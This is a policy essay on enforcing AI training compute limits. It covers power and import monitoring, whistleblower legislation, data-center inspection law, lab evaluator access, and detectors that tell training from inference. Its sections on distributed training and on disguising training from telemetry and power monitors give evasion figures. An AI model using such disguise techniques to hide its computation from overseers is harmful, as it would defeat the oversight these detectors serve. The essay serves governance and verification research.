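A company can put a cluster in an unremarkable building, but it still has to get power. A 45-megawatt customer normally needs its own substation and months of planning with the utility, while a 4.5-megawatt customer can often connect to existing local lines, so its application attracts less attention.

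Governments differ in how much of this they collect. Texas's 2025 law on large electricity users, SB 6, applies to users of at least 75 megawatts, more than the example run would draw, although regulators can set a lower threshold. Since 2024, EU rules have required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. Those rules would cover both clusters. To find owners who haven't reported, officials would need to compare the EU's database with utilities' lists of large customers.

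An official can estimate a data center's computation from its electricity meter readings. The example run uses about 97,000 megawatt-hours on H100-class chips, which gives about 10^21 FLOP per megawatt-hour. On the newer B200-class chips, the same electricity would give about 1.6×10^26 FLOP in total. The official therefore needs to know which chips are in the building. Even then, the result is an upper estimate, since some of the electricity may have gone to other work. Wasil and colleagues caution that such rough measurements may reveal only large violations.

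A site with its own generators may not appear in a utility's accounts, but it still has to buy fuel, and in many places it needs an air-pollution permit. If a data center takes its power directly from a neighbouring power station, officials can compare the electricity the station generates with the amount it sells to other customers.

Building permits can reveal a project before the chips arrive, because they often describe the wiring, cooling and generators. But local offices hold them, often in different formats, and the applicant may be a newly formed company that describes the building as a warehouse. If the utility application for the same site requested 45 megawatts, which a warehouse doesn't usually need, an official who had both documents would have good reason to ask questions. Most countries would need to bring these records together before anyone could search them nationally.

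### Purchases, payments and imports

A large cluster also requires purchases that an ordinary business doesn't make. Its servers commonly exchange data at 400 gigabits per second or more, and the example run needs a fast connection for each of its 32,000 chips. A company that only hosts websites has little use for that many fast connections. The chips also need powerful cooling, often with liquid piped through the servers. Manufacturers of networking and cooling equipment could report large orders to the government, as banks report large cash transactions, though no general rule appears to require manufacturers to do so.

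Customs officials can look for the same pattern in imports. If a region's declared data centers need 5,000 chips and importers bring in 40,000, the other 35,000 need an explanation. Officials can cross-check against registries and sales records. Wasil and colleagues note that this method misses chips made within the country and older chips already there.

Regulators could also look for undeclared data centers by tracking payments. Wasil and colleagues describe how, in the early 2010s, a bank's suspicious activity report led US investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. Rahman argues that purchases worth millions to billions of dollars are "easily detectable" when private companies make them in market economies.

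The record on smuggling makes that look optimistic. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, cites reports that at least eight Chinese networks each made deals worth more than $100 million, about the price of the smaller cluster's chips. Investigators and journalists learned of these networks, but apparently only after the chips had moved. Suppliers could have raised the alarm earlier, and they have some legal reason to pay attention. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, notes that US export law treats wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

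### Why a building doesn't prove a training run

An undeclared site that draws 45 megawatts may be training a forbidden model, running a chatbot, or mining bitcoin. Bitcoin miners also fill plain buildings with machines that give off a lot of heat, though their specialised chips can't train a model. Images and meter readings alone can't show which of these a site is doing, but they can justify questioning the owner and perhaps asking to enter.

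Searching for small sites produces more false leads because there are more small sites to check. Suppose a country has 200 sites of around 45 megawatts and 2,000 of around 4.5 megawatts. If a screening method wrongly flagged 2 percent of innocent sites, inspectors would visit about four of the larger ones and 40 of the smaller ones. Combining several kinds of evidence would shorten the list. A building with unexplained power use, a large order of network equipment and no declared data center should be inspected before one with high power use alone.

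### Training spread over many sites

Some developers may not need a large building to train a frontier model. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could carry out a training run above every existing or proposed compute threshold using clusters too small for any existing or proposed registration rule to cover. This is a projection, since the largest published run of this kind used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

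The paper proposes registering every cluster that exceeds the capacity of 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). An earlier proposal for an international agreement used the same threshold for speed but had none for memory, so it would have missed some clusters capable of training large models. Rahman expects the memory threshold to make evasion more expensive but not impossible.

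Sixteen H100s fill only two ordinary AI servers, so the register would include many universities and small companies that have no plans to train a frontier model. Rahman considers the burden low because research workstations and single eight-chip servers would stay below the limit. Registering all the sites above it would still take much more administrative work than registering a few dozen very large ones.

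Rahman warns that officials who find one small cluster may be unable to prove it was part of a larger training run. A registration rule would let them act against the cluster without that proof, then use its purchase records and information from its staff to look for the other clusters.

### Why a large run is hard to keep secret

Training a frontier model takes many people. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models lists more than 500 contributors, though a secret project could probably manage with fewer. Keeping the hardware running also takes staff. Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training the largest of those models on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example run would have nearly 1,400 failures, about 15 a day, and technicians would have to deal with many of them. Rahman adds that a run spread over many sites needs even more people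 to buy, install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report it.

Whether an employee reports an illegal training run depends more on how many employees understand what they are seeing than on how many there are in total. If 200 people know that a run is illegal and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87 percent. With 20 people, it is only 18 percent. Both figures assume that employees decide independently, but colleagues who have the same manager and own stock in the company may all stay quiet for the same reasons.

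The Manhattan Project is the best-known counterexample. It employed more than 100,000 people, yet most of them didn't know its purpose, and the public didn't learn it until August 1945. Soviet intelligence knew earlier because it had sources inside the project. A technician who replaces broken chips may also not know whether the cluster is training a model or what its licence allows. A regulator could partly fix this at licensed laboratories by requiring them to tell everyone who works on a training run what the compute limit is and how to report a breach.

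Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well informant programmes work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. An employer may also try to stop staff from contacting the authorities. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give each employee a chance to speak without having to initiate contact. Rahman expects informant programmes to be highly effective against companies and other private groups but not against governments, since one country's programme can't easily reach people working on another government's secret project.

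Intelligence agencies can try to recruit such people or intercept their communications without the other government's consent. Baker and colleagues point out that the results are hard for outsiders to verify. The mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war are a reason to seek physical evidence before acting on secret reports.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The US Congress has considered paying people who report illegal chip exports. A Senate bill, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, would give the Commerce Department 120 days to set up a reward programme and a secure website for reports. A person whose information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collected.

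People who aren't US citizens could also claim a reward, which matters because most diversion happens abroad. The information would have to be new to the department, and the informant would have to provide it voluntarily and under penalty of perjury. The bill excludes federal employees acting within their duties and anyone on certain sanctions or export-control lists. Informants could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but the department could require a name before paying.

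Compliance officers and internal auditors are in a good position to notice an unexplained cluster, but the bill limits their rewards. One exception applies if they told the company's senior compliance or legal staff, or their own supervisor, and at least 120 days have passed. The example run would end a month before that waiting period did. Two other exceptions apply without a wait, one if the information is needed to prevent serious financial harm and the other if the company is obstructing an investigation. None of the three mentions danger to the public, so an auditor who feared what a model could do might have to argue that it would also cause serious financial harm.

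The bill forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten or harass a whistleblower for making a lawful report. A person who won a retaliation case in federal court would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. But the bill defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Secretary of Commerce, so an employee who had told only a manager might have no protection. A technician at a foreign data center could qualify for a reward but would probably have difficulty suing a local employer in an American court.

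Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. It would update the informant at least every 90 days. A report that arrived after day 30 of the example run might not get its first decision until the run was over. A training rule would need a much faster procedure for reports of a run in progress, perhaps a decision within a day or two on whether to ask for the records.

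The programme would cover export control violations, so it could reward someone who reported chips in the wrong country or a foreign data center that broke BIS's November rule on remote access. It would not cover an American laboratory that exceeded a domestic compute limit with legally purchased chips. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorized training runs.

According to CongressDocket, the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and the House received it the next day but has not sent it to a committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April (US House of Representatives, 2026). The full House appears not to have voted on either version by early December. The bill isn't among the three chip measures that The Korea Times lists in the Senate's annual defence bill, and it faces the same 3 January deadline as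 the Chip Security Act.

### Whether rewards bring in useful information

The bill follows a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which also pays 10 to 30 percent. In one case described by Wasil and colleagues, three informants revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of customers' money. The bank paid a $415 million settlement in 2016, and the informants received $83 million, or 20 percent. IAPS's *Issue Brief* reports that the SEC has also received information from more than 130 countries.

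The Merrill Lynch case doesn't show how many people stayed silent in other cases, or whether the three would have spoken without a reward. Comparing industries gives better evidence. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where a federal law often lets informants share in the money the government recovers, and 14 percent in industries where such rewards were less available. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because health care also differs from those industries in other ways.

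Tax cases suggest that whistleblower rewards can be large but slow to arrive. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, began telling US authorities in 2007 how the Swiss bank helped Americans hide money. The Internal Revenue Service paid him $104 million in 2012, after he had served a prison sentence for his own part in the scheme. An employee who helped set up an illegal training run would face a similar risk of prison, and might care more about a promise of leniency for reporting early than about a percentage of a future fine.

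Some people report without a promise of payment. IAPS notes that an anonymous tip led Singapore's police to arrest three people in March 2025 over the alleged smuggling of $390 million of AI servers. At $30,000 a chip, that sum would buy up to 13,000 chips, well over what the smaller cluster needs.

A percentage of a fine may also be a poor reward for preventing a violation. If an engineer reports a run on day 5 and officials stop it, a court may impose a smaller fine than if the run had finished. The bill partly allows for this by making timeliness one of the factors that determine the percentage. A programme for training runs could go further by paying a fixed sum for any report that leads officials to halt an illegal run.

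Regulators also need enough investigators to follow up on faster reports. The US investigation of Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, began in 2024 and is still open, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

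## Inspecting a data center: legal powers and access

Once officials suspect unauthorized training at a data center, someone has to go inside, count the chips and secure the records. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the EU appears to have given any official a general power to enter a data center to check whether a training run is lawful. American officials need a warrant or the owner's consent, and BIS officers abroad need the host government's agreement. EU officials can demand documents and test a model, but those powers don't let them enter a building. The outsiders who see frontier training most closely have access because the developers invited them.

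### When American officials need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. To search a data center without the owner's consent, investigators normally have to convince a judge that it probably contains evidence of a crime. No federal law makes it a crime to exceed a compute limit, so they would need to suspect some other crime, such as smuggling chips or lying to the government.

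Regulators can use an administrative warrant, which is easier to get than a criminal search warrant. The leading case is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), in which the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed one, but that inspectors could get a warrant without evidence against the particular firm. They can instead show a judge that they chose the firm under a neutral plan, such as picking firms at random from a risky industry. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the visit can still be a surprise. But administrative warrants are for enforcing regulatory laws, and Congress hasn't passed a law regulating training runs.

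Businesses that the government already regulates closely have less protection from warrantless inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that turned up stolen cars, and it set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and it must need warrantless inspections to make the regulation work. The law must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and by limiting when inspectors come and what they may search.

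The Court read this exception narrowly in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which struck down a city rule requiring hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. It held that hotels must first have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The majority said the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It excluded hotels partly because running one poses no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare."

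For the purposes of warrantless inspection, data centers today probably resemble hotels more than mines. Federal inspectors must visit every underground coal mine at least four times a year without advance notice, and the Supreme Court has upheld warrantless mine inspections. A law that licensed frontier training because of its dangers would make data centers more like mines. But a court would probably reject a law that treated all data centers as dangerous, because most of them do work such as storing photographs or processing payrolls.

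A statute on surprise inspections would therefore have the best chance of surviving a court challenge if it covered only licensed developers and clusters above a set size. It should explain why advance notice would defeat the inspections, name the officials who may enter, and limit their hours, the areas they search and the records they take. It should also provide for quick warrants without notice, in case a court rejects the warrantless inspections. Under *Patel*, officers who reasonably suspect tampering may guard records while a judge hears an objection, so the statute could let inspectors freeze a data center's logs in the same way.

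### End-use checks abroad

BIS already inspects some sites in other countries. In an end-use check, an official visits the buyer of an American export to confirm that the declared user has the goods at the declared location. BIS completed about 1,500 checks in fiscal year 2023, covering all kinds of controlled exports, not only chips. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Embassy staff and agents on short trips from the United States carried out some of the checks.

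These officials have no right to enter a data center in another country. They need the host government's consent and usually the company's cooperation. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits. In 2022, BIS responded to delays by setting two 60-day deadlines. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can start adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to the company harder. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List. The example run would finish a month before the second deadline.

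A successful check shows only that a certain number of chips were at a certain address on one day, not where they were a month later or what they computed. Officials who only count servers can also mistake dummies for real ones, as prosecutors alleged in the $2.5 billion server case.

### What the EU can demand

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over documents and other information. The technical documentation required by the Act includes the training time and the amount of computation used, so the Office could use a request to check whether a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

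The office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered model safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data. Public descriptions of the requests don't mention the size of any training run.

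Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that obstructs the evaluation risks a fine, but neither article gives officials a right to enter premises.

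The EU does have a new inspection power, but it applies to AI systems. A system is a product such as a chatbot, and a model is the component that generates its answers. Since late July, Article 75a has given the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over certain systems, including those a company builds on its own model. The European Union's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* takes those powers from a 2019 product safety regulation, which allows unannounced visits and entry to business premises. Officials can also interview people during an inspection.

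An official could therefore visit a developer about its chatbot, and might learn something about the model behind it. It is much less clear whether the official could use this power to check an unreleased model, since there would be no product to investigate. The power also doesn't extend to a data center in Texas. The office has few people for such work. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

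### Powers proposed in Congress

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most direct American proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed further laws. The Energy Secretary could use subpoenas, written questions and inspections to check compliance with the halt and collect information for quarterly reports. These reports would cover each site's energy, water, noise and finances, but not its training runs.

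The bill's definition includes sites above 20 megawatts with powerful racks or liquid cooling, so the example run's 45-megawatt site would almost certainly qualify. A 4.5-megawatt site would qualify only if its owner used it for AI "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. The bill also sets no rules on notice, warrants or the scope of a search. Under *Burger*, a court would probably require the Energy Secretary's inspectors to get a warrant if an owner refused them entry.

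U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democratic and Republican cosponsors, would have the Commerce Department license private, independent verification organizations to continuously assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk. Only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hire one, and only if, over three years, they had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. This requirement probably wouldn't cover the unlicensed tenant or the hidden-cluster firm.

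A developer would have to give its verifier "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the work. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes this as access "at any time", which is stronger than the bill's wording. A company that took three days to answer a request might still call its response timely. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Ninety days of refusal would cost up to $90 million for a single violation, less than the $140 million cost of the example run.

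Verifiers would report at least every six months, so the example run could begin and end between two reports. They would also have to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time.

The duty with the shortest deadline would apply when a verifier determines that inadequate safeguards on a model pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier would then have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order. The 72 hours would start when the verifier makes that determination, which may be weeks after it first suspects a problem. An excessive training run wouldn't trigger the duty unless it also posed such a risk.

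*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. The House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. Even if it became law that month, the licensing rules would not be due until June 2027. Developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, so access might not begin until mid-2028.

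| Power | Entry to a data center | Notice | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal warrant | Yes | None required | Available for existing crimes only |
| US administrative warrant | Yes | None required | No law on training runs to enforce |
| BIS end-use check abroad | With the host government's consent | Often arranged in advance | In use for exported goods |
| EU Articles 91 and 92 | No | The request sets a deadline | In force for models |
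| EU Article 75a | Yes, within the EU | None required | In force for certain AI systems |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Yes | Not specified | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | Probably, as part of access to systems | On request | Introduced |

### What became of the laboratories' pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

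Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its promise. In October it gave company hardware, office space and access to internal systems to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. If the restriction on architecture covers the number of weights, an evaluator checking a compute limit can't use the usual formula to estimate the size of a training run and would need the hardware records.

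On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organisations may see some of the company's source code, training data and partly trained models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR's two assessments will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. That may be the closest any outsider has come to watching a frontier training run, but METR will study the model's alignment and how OpenAI monitors the model, not whether the run stays within a limit.

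Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and said it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the company hasn't met the September pledge.

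Independence is also a problem. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that an open letter from evaluators argued against such ties. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But no law requires Anthropic to keep METR in the building, whereas a bank can't end its own supervision.

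### A visit, step by step

Suppose inspectors arrive with a warrant at a site that has declared 32,000 H100s and holds a licence for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. No regulator appears to have published a procedure for such a visit, but inspectors could borrow most of one from other fields.

Inspectors should secure the records first, because an employee can delete a log in seconds, possibly from another city, while moving 4,000 servers takes days. The inspection order should take effect when they arrive and forbid the whole company to delete anything. Their technicians then copy the job schedules, network records and lists of saved models, and calculate a hash of each copy, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The copies can stay on site under seal until a court or regulator decides who may read them.

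Next, the inspectors count the chips. If scanning the label on each of the 4,000 servers takes 30 seconds, four people can finish in a little over eight hours. Labels are easy to fake, so the inspectors also choose some servers at random and have their chips sign a fresh random number, as in a location check. If 5 percent of the servers were dummies, a sample of 60 would include at least one about 95 percent of the time. Sampling declared machines won't reveal undeclared ones, so the inspectors also have to compare the floor plans with the building and open every room.

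The cables show which servers can work together. An owner might describe a site as ten small clusters, but fast connections between them would let the site work as one large cluster. Inspectors should also check cables that leave the building, because they may lead to a second site. They can use the electricity meter to check the chip count. The declared chips should draw about 45 megawatts. If the meter has been showing 60, the extra 15 megawatts could power more than 10,000 undeclared chips.

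Inspectors should interview staff separately, without a manager in the room. Technicians can say how often they replaced parts and when the machines became busy, and engineers can say which jobs were running. The inspectors then compare those answers with the logs. In the United States, employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, but a company can't withhold its business records on that ground.

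Before leaving, the inspectors put tamper-evident seals on the copied records and on any machines they need to examine again. A seal shows whether someone has opened a cabinet but can't prevent it, so breaking one must carry a penalty, as it does in EU competition law. In 2008, the European Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal at its offices. The sealed records then go to specialists, who try to work out what the chips were computing.

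### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

In Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned the limits of visiting only declared sites. During the 1980s its inspectors regularly checked the declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre and found none missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors hadn't visited.

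The same could happen with AI chips. A laboratory could pass every inspection of its declared cluster while training an unauthorized model in the next building. Inspectors need the right to enter the rest of a site, and other places if they have good reason. They also need access to purchase and electricity records to work out where to look.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places in the countries that accept it. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but only two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. Rehman wants chip inspections to follow nuclear practice by adding random or very short-notice visits to scheduled ones.

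AI inspectors may need to give even less notice than nuclear inspectors. Enriching uranium leaves particles that can survive cleaning. In 2003 the IAEA found enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop even though Iran had delayed the sampling and renovated the building. Computation leaves no such residue. A day's notice gives an owner ample time to stop the job and erase the logs and saved weights, after which the chips look the same as any others. It would be safer for large sites to send sealed logs continuously to an outside custodian, so that inspections relied less on surprise.

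### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers object that inspectors could expose their trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI raised this concern when they negotiated with evaluators, and Reuters' sources said the information the companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks. Much of an inspection doesn't raise this problem, because counting chips and reading a meter reveal nothing about how a model works. The number of weights and the amount of training data are harder to handle, because they are valuable secrets and also some of the best evidence of a run's size. Inspectors could examine those figures on site and report only whether the run exceeded its limit. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose narrow confidentiality rules, but verifiers would have to disclose any material restriction on their access.

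The security objection to inspections is that anyone given access to a model's weights could steal them or be tricked into helping a thief. Inspectors can reduce the risk by leaving their own devices outside and working on isolated machines under supervision. These precautions are less reassuring when the inspectors are foreign than when they are domestic. Newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and a Chinese laboratory would have reason to fear the same from American inspectors.

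The direct cost to a developer is modest, and most of the inspection steps don't require stopping the chips. If inspectors made the developer stop all 32,000, the idle time would cost about $64,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour, or $1.5 million for a full day, about 1 percent of the cost of the run.

Staffing is a bigger problem for governments. US nuclear regulators generally keep at least two resident inspectors at each operating power plant. Doing the same at the 20 largest AI sites would take 40 people, more than the EU's whole evaluation unit. Article 75a lets the AI Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but even with funding, it would take time to hire or train inspectors who understand both large clusters and the law of evidence.

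## Telling a forbidden training run from permitted computing

After inspectors have counted a cluster's chips and sealed its records, specialists still have to work out what the chips computed. By December 2026, researchers could tell training from inference on a single chip or an eight-chip server with more than 95 percent accuracy in laboratory tests. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that any method works on a frontier cluster whose owner is trying to deceive the inspectors.

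### Why one cluster can do both

When a model answers a question, the chips perform a forward pass, combining the input with the model's weights to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An update then changes the weights. The same chips can perform all three steps, so a laboratory licensed to serve customers already has chips it could use for a forbidden training run.

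Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of this work is inference. If a reinforcement learning run took 10^26 FLOP and 80 percent of that went to generating attempts, a detector that recognised only the other steps would count only 2×10^25 FLOP. A law therefore has to specify whether the attempts count towards the limit. If they do, inspectors must link large amounts of seemingly ordinary inference to the model it helped to train.

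### From Shavit's proposal to the six-layer scheme

Yonadav Shavit set out the first detailed scheme for checking training runs in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights held in their memory. The developer would keep enough records to show which training run had produced those weights, and inspectors would re-run parts of it to check. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could train on chips outside the system.

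*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) later examined what cloud providers could learn about a customer's job by combining several measurements of it. Scher and Thiergart compared many methods and judged that the vast majority needed years of further research.

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues organised the options into six layers:

1. Security features built into AI chips.
2. Network taps that copy the data passing between chips.
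3. Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Intelligence gathering.

Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself once fully developed, so a violator would have to defeat all six. The last three could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress.

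The layers are less independent than they appear in the list. The second and third both need guards or seals to stop the owner from tampering with equipment, and both may need a separate computing cluster that the owner and the inspectors trust. A failure in the guards, seals or cluster could weaken both layers.

### Power use and chip telemetry

Training leaves a physical trace because its steps use the chip in different ways. The weight update, for example, mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use dips briefly.

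Nvidia chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and similar measurements. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine chip models. Their software classified 98.2 percent of the recordings correctly. It recognised 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work as training.

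They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the detector. It caught an average of 95.2 percent of training under disguises it hadn't seen. When they designed the disguise knowing how an earlier detector worked, the rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent. Training spread over several chips was easier to recognise, and the detector caught at least 99.6 percent of it, but the largest test used only eight chips.

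These results depend on readings that have not been falsified. A cloud provider can collect them from its own machines, so the method is suited to detecting an unlicensed tenant, who controls only the software running on the rented machines. A laboratory that owns its chips could report false readings unless the hardware protected and signed them.

An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their software used five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen.

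They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent. The improved detector caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of them, even when it had no examples of the disguise being tested. The fourth mixed a lot of inference with updates to a small set of added weights, and the detector caught only 48 to 88 percent of cases. Adding a check for the dip in power during an update raised that to at least 98 percent. This disguise would also limit how a developer could change the model.

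Both detectors learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work an operator had declared and flagged anything different. On one H200 running a small model of 168 million weights, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for most of that time.

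This method depends on the original recording containing only permitted work. If the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor may later classify training as normal. The monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden run when training made up only about 5 percent of one part of the recording. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, repeat it on several days and regularly test the monitor with known training runs, including ones that closely resemble the declared work.

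An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be scientific computing. In one test, the monitor raised an alarm when the chip ran the computations for training but discarded every update.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

A regulator may want to know how much computation took place as well as what kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter would leave possible. In simplified form:

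hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in other energy use) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can declare energy-intensive work, do it in a way that uses less energy, and use the energy saved for hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the machine's spare time.

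On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This upper limit is cautious, but a schedule that matched the expected energy use still hid work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. With the most extra checks, including re-running declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 0.059.

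A laboratory running 100,000 H100s at full speed could perform about 7.8×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the A100 result carried over, a developer could still hide 0.059 of that from a power meter with all the extra checks. That is about 4.6×10^25 FLOP, more than four times a limit of 10^25.

A power meter for the whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip, but it combines the signals from thousands of machines. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that the best disguise escaped detection in 13 percent of day-long runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Those figures come from modelled data centers, so they still need testing in a real one.

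### Limits on links between chips

Inspectors could instead make a large training run impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips training a model together must keep exchanging large updates, while chips running a model to answer users' questions mainly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

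The example run's 32,000 chips would form 250 such groups. If each group could send 10 megabytes per second, which is ample for text, one 2-terabyte update for a trillion-weight model would take 2.3 days to send, and 100,000 updates would take more than 600 years. The 500-fold reduction in traffic that researchers have achieved on small models would cut that to about 15 months. Another fivefold improvement would bring it back to about 90 days, so a limit that works today might not work for long.

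A single group could still train a smaller model. At the example run's efficiency, 128 H100s perform about 4×10^23 FLOP in 90 days, well below a limit of 10^25.

The method reveals almost nothing about a model, but the operator has to rewire the data center, and inspectors must make sure nobody adds a cable. It also works much better for text than for video, which needs far more bandwidth. Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap, because groups of chips could still generate attempts despite the slow links while a smaller cluster elsewhere updated the model. To close this gap, inspectors would need to check where the attempts were sent and look for undeclared chips.

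*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the company Lucid Computing, proposes adding a device that sends customers' requests to groups at random, which would make it harder for an operator to coordinate training across the groups. Link limits don't appear to have been publicly tested at frontier scale.

### Signed records from the chip

A chip could record which program it loaded, how long the program ran and a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. It would sign the record with a secret key, as in a location check, so the owner couldn't alter it later without inspectors noticing.

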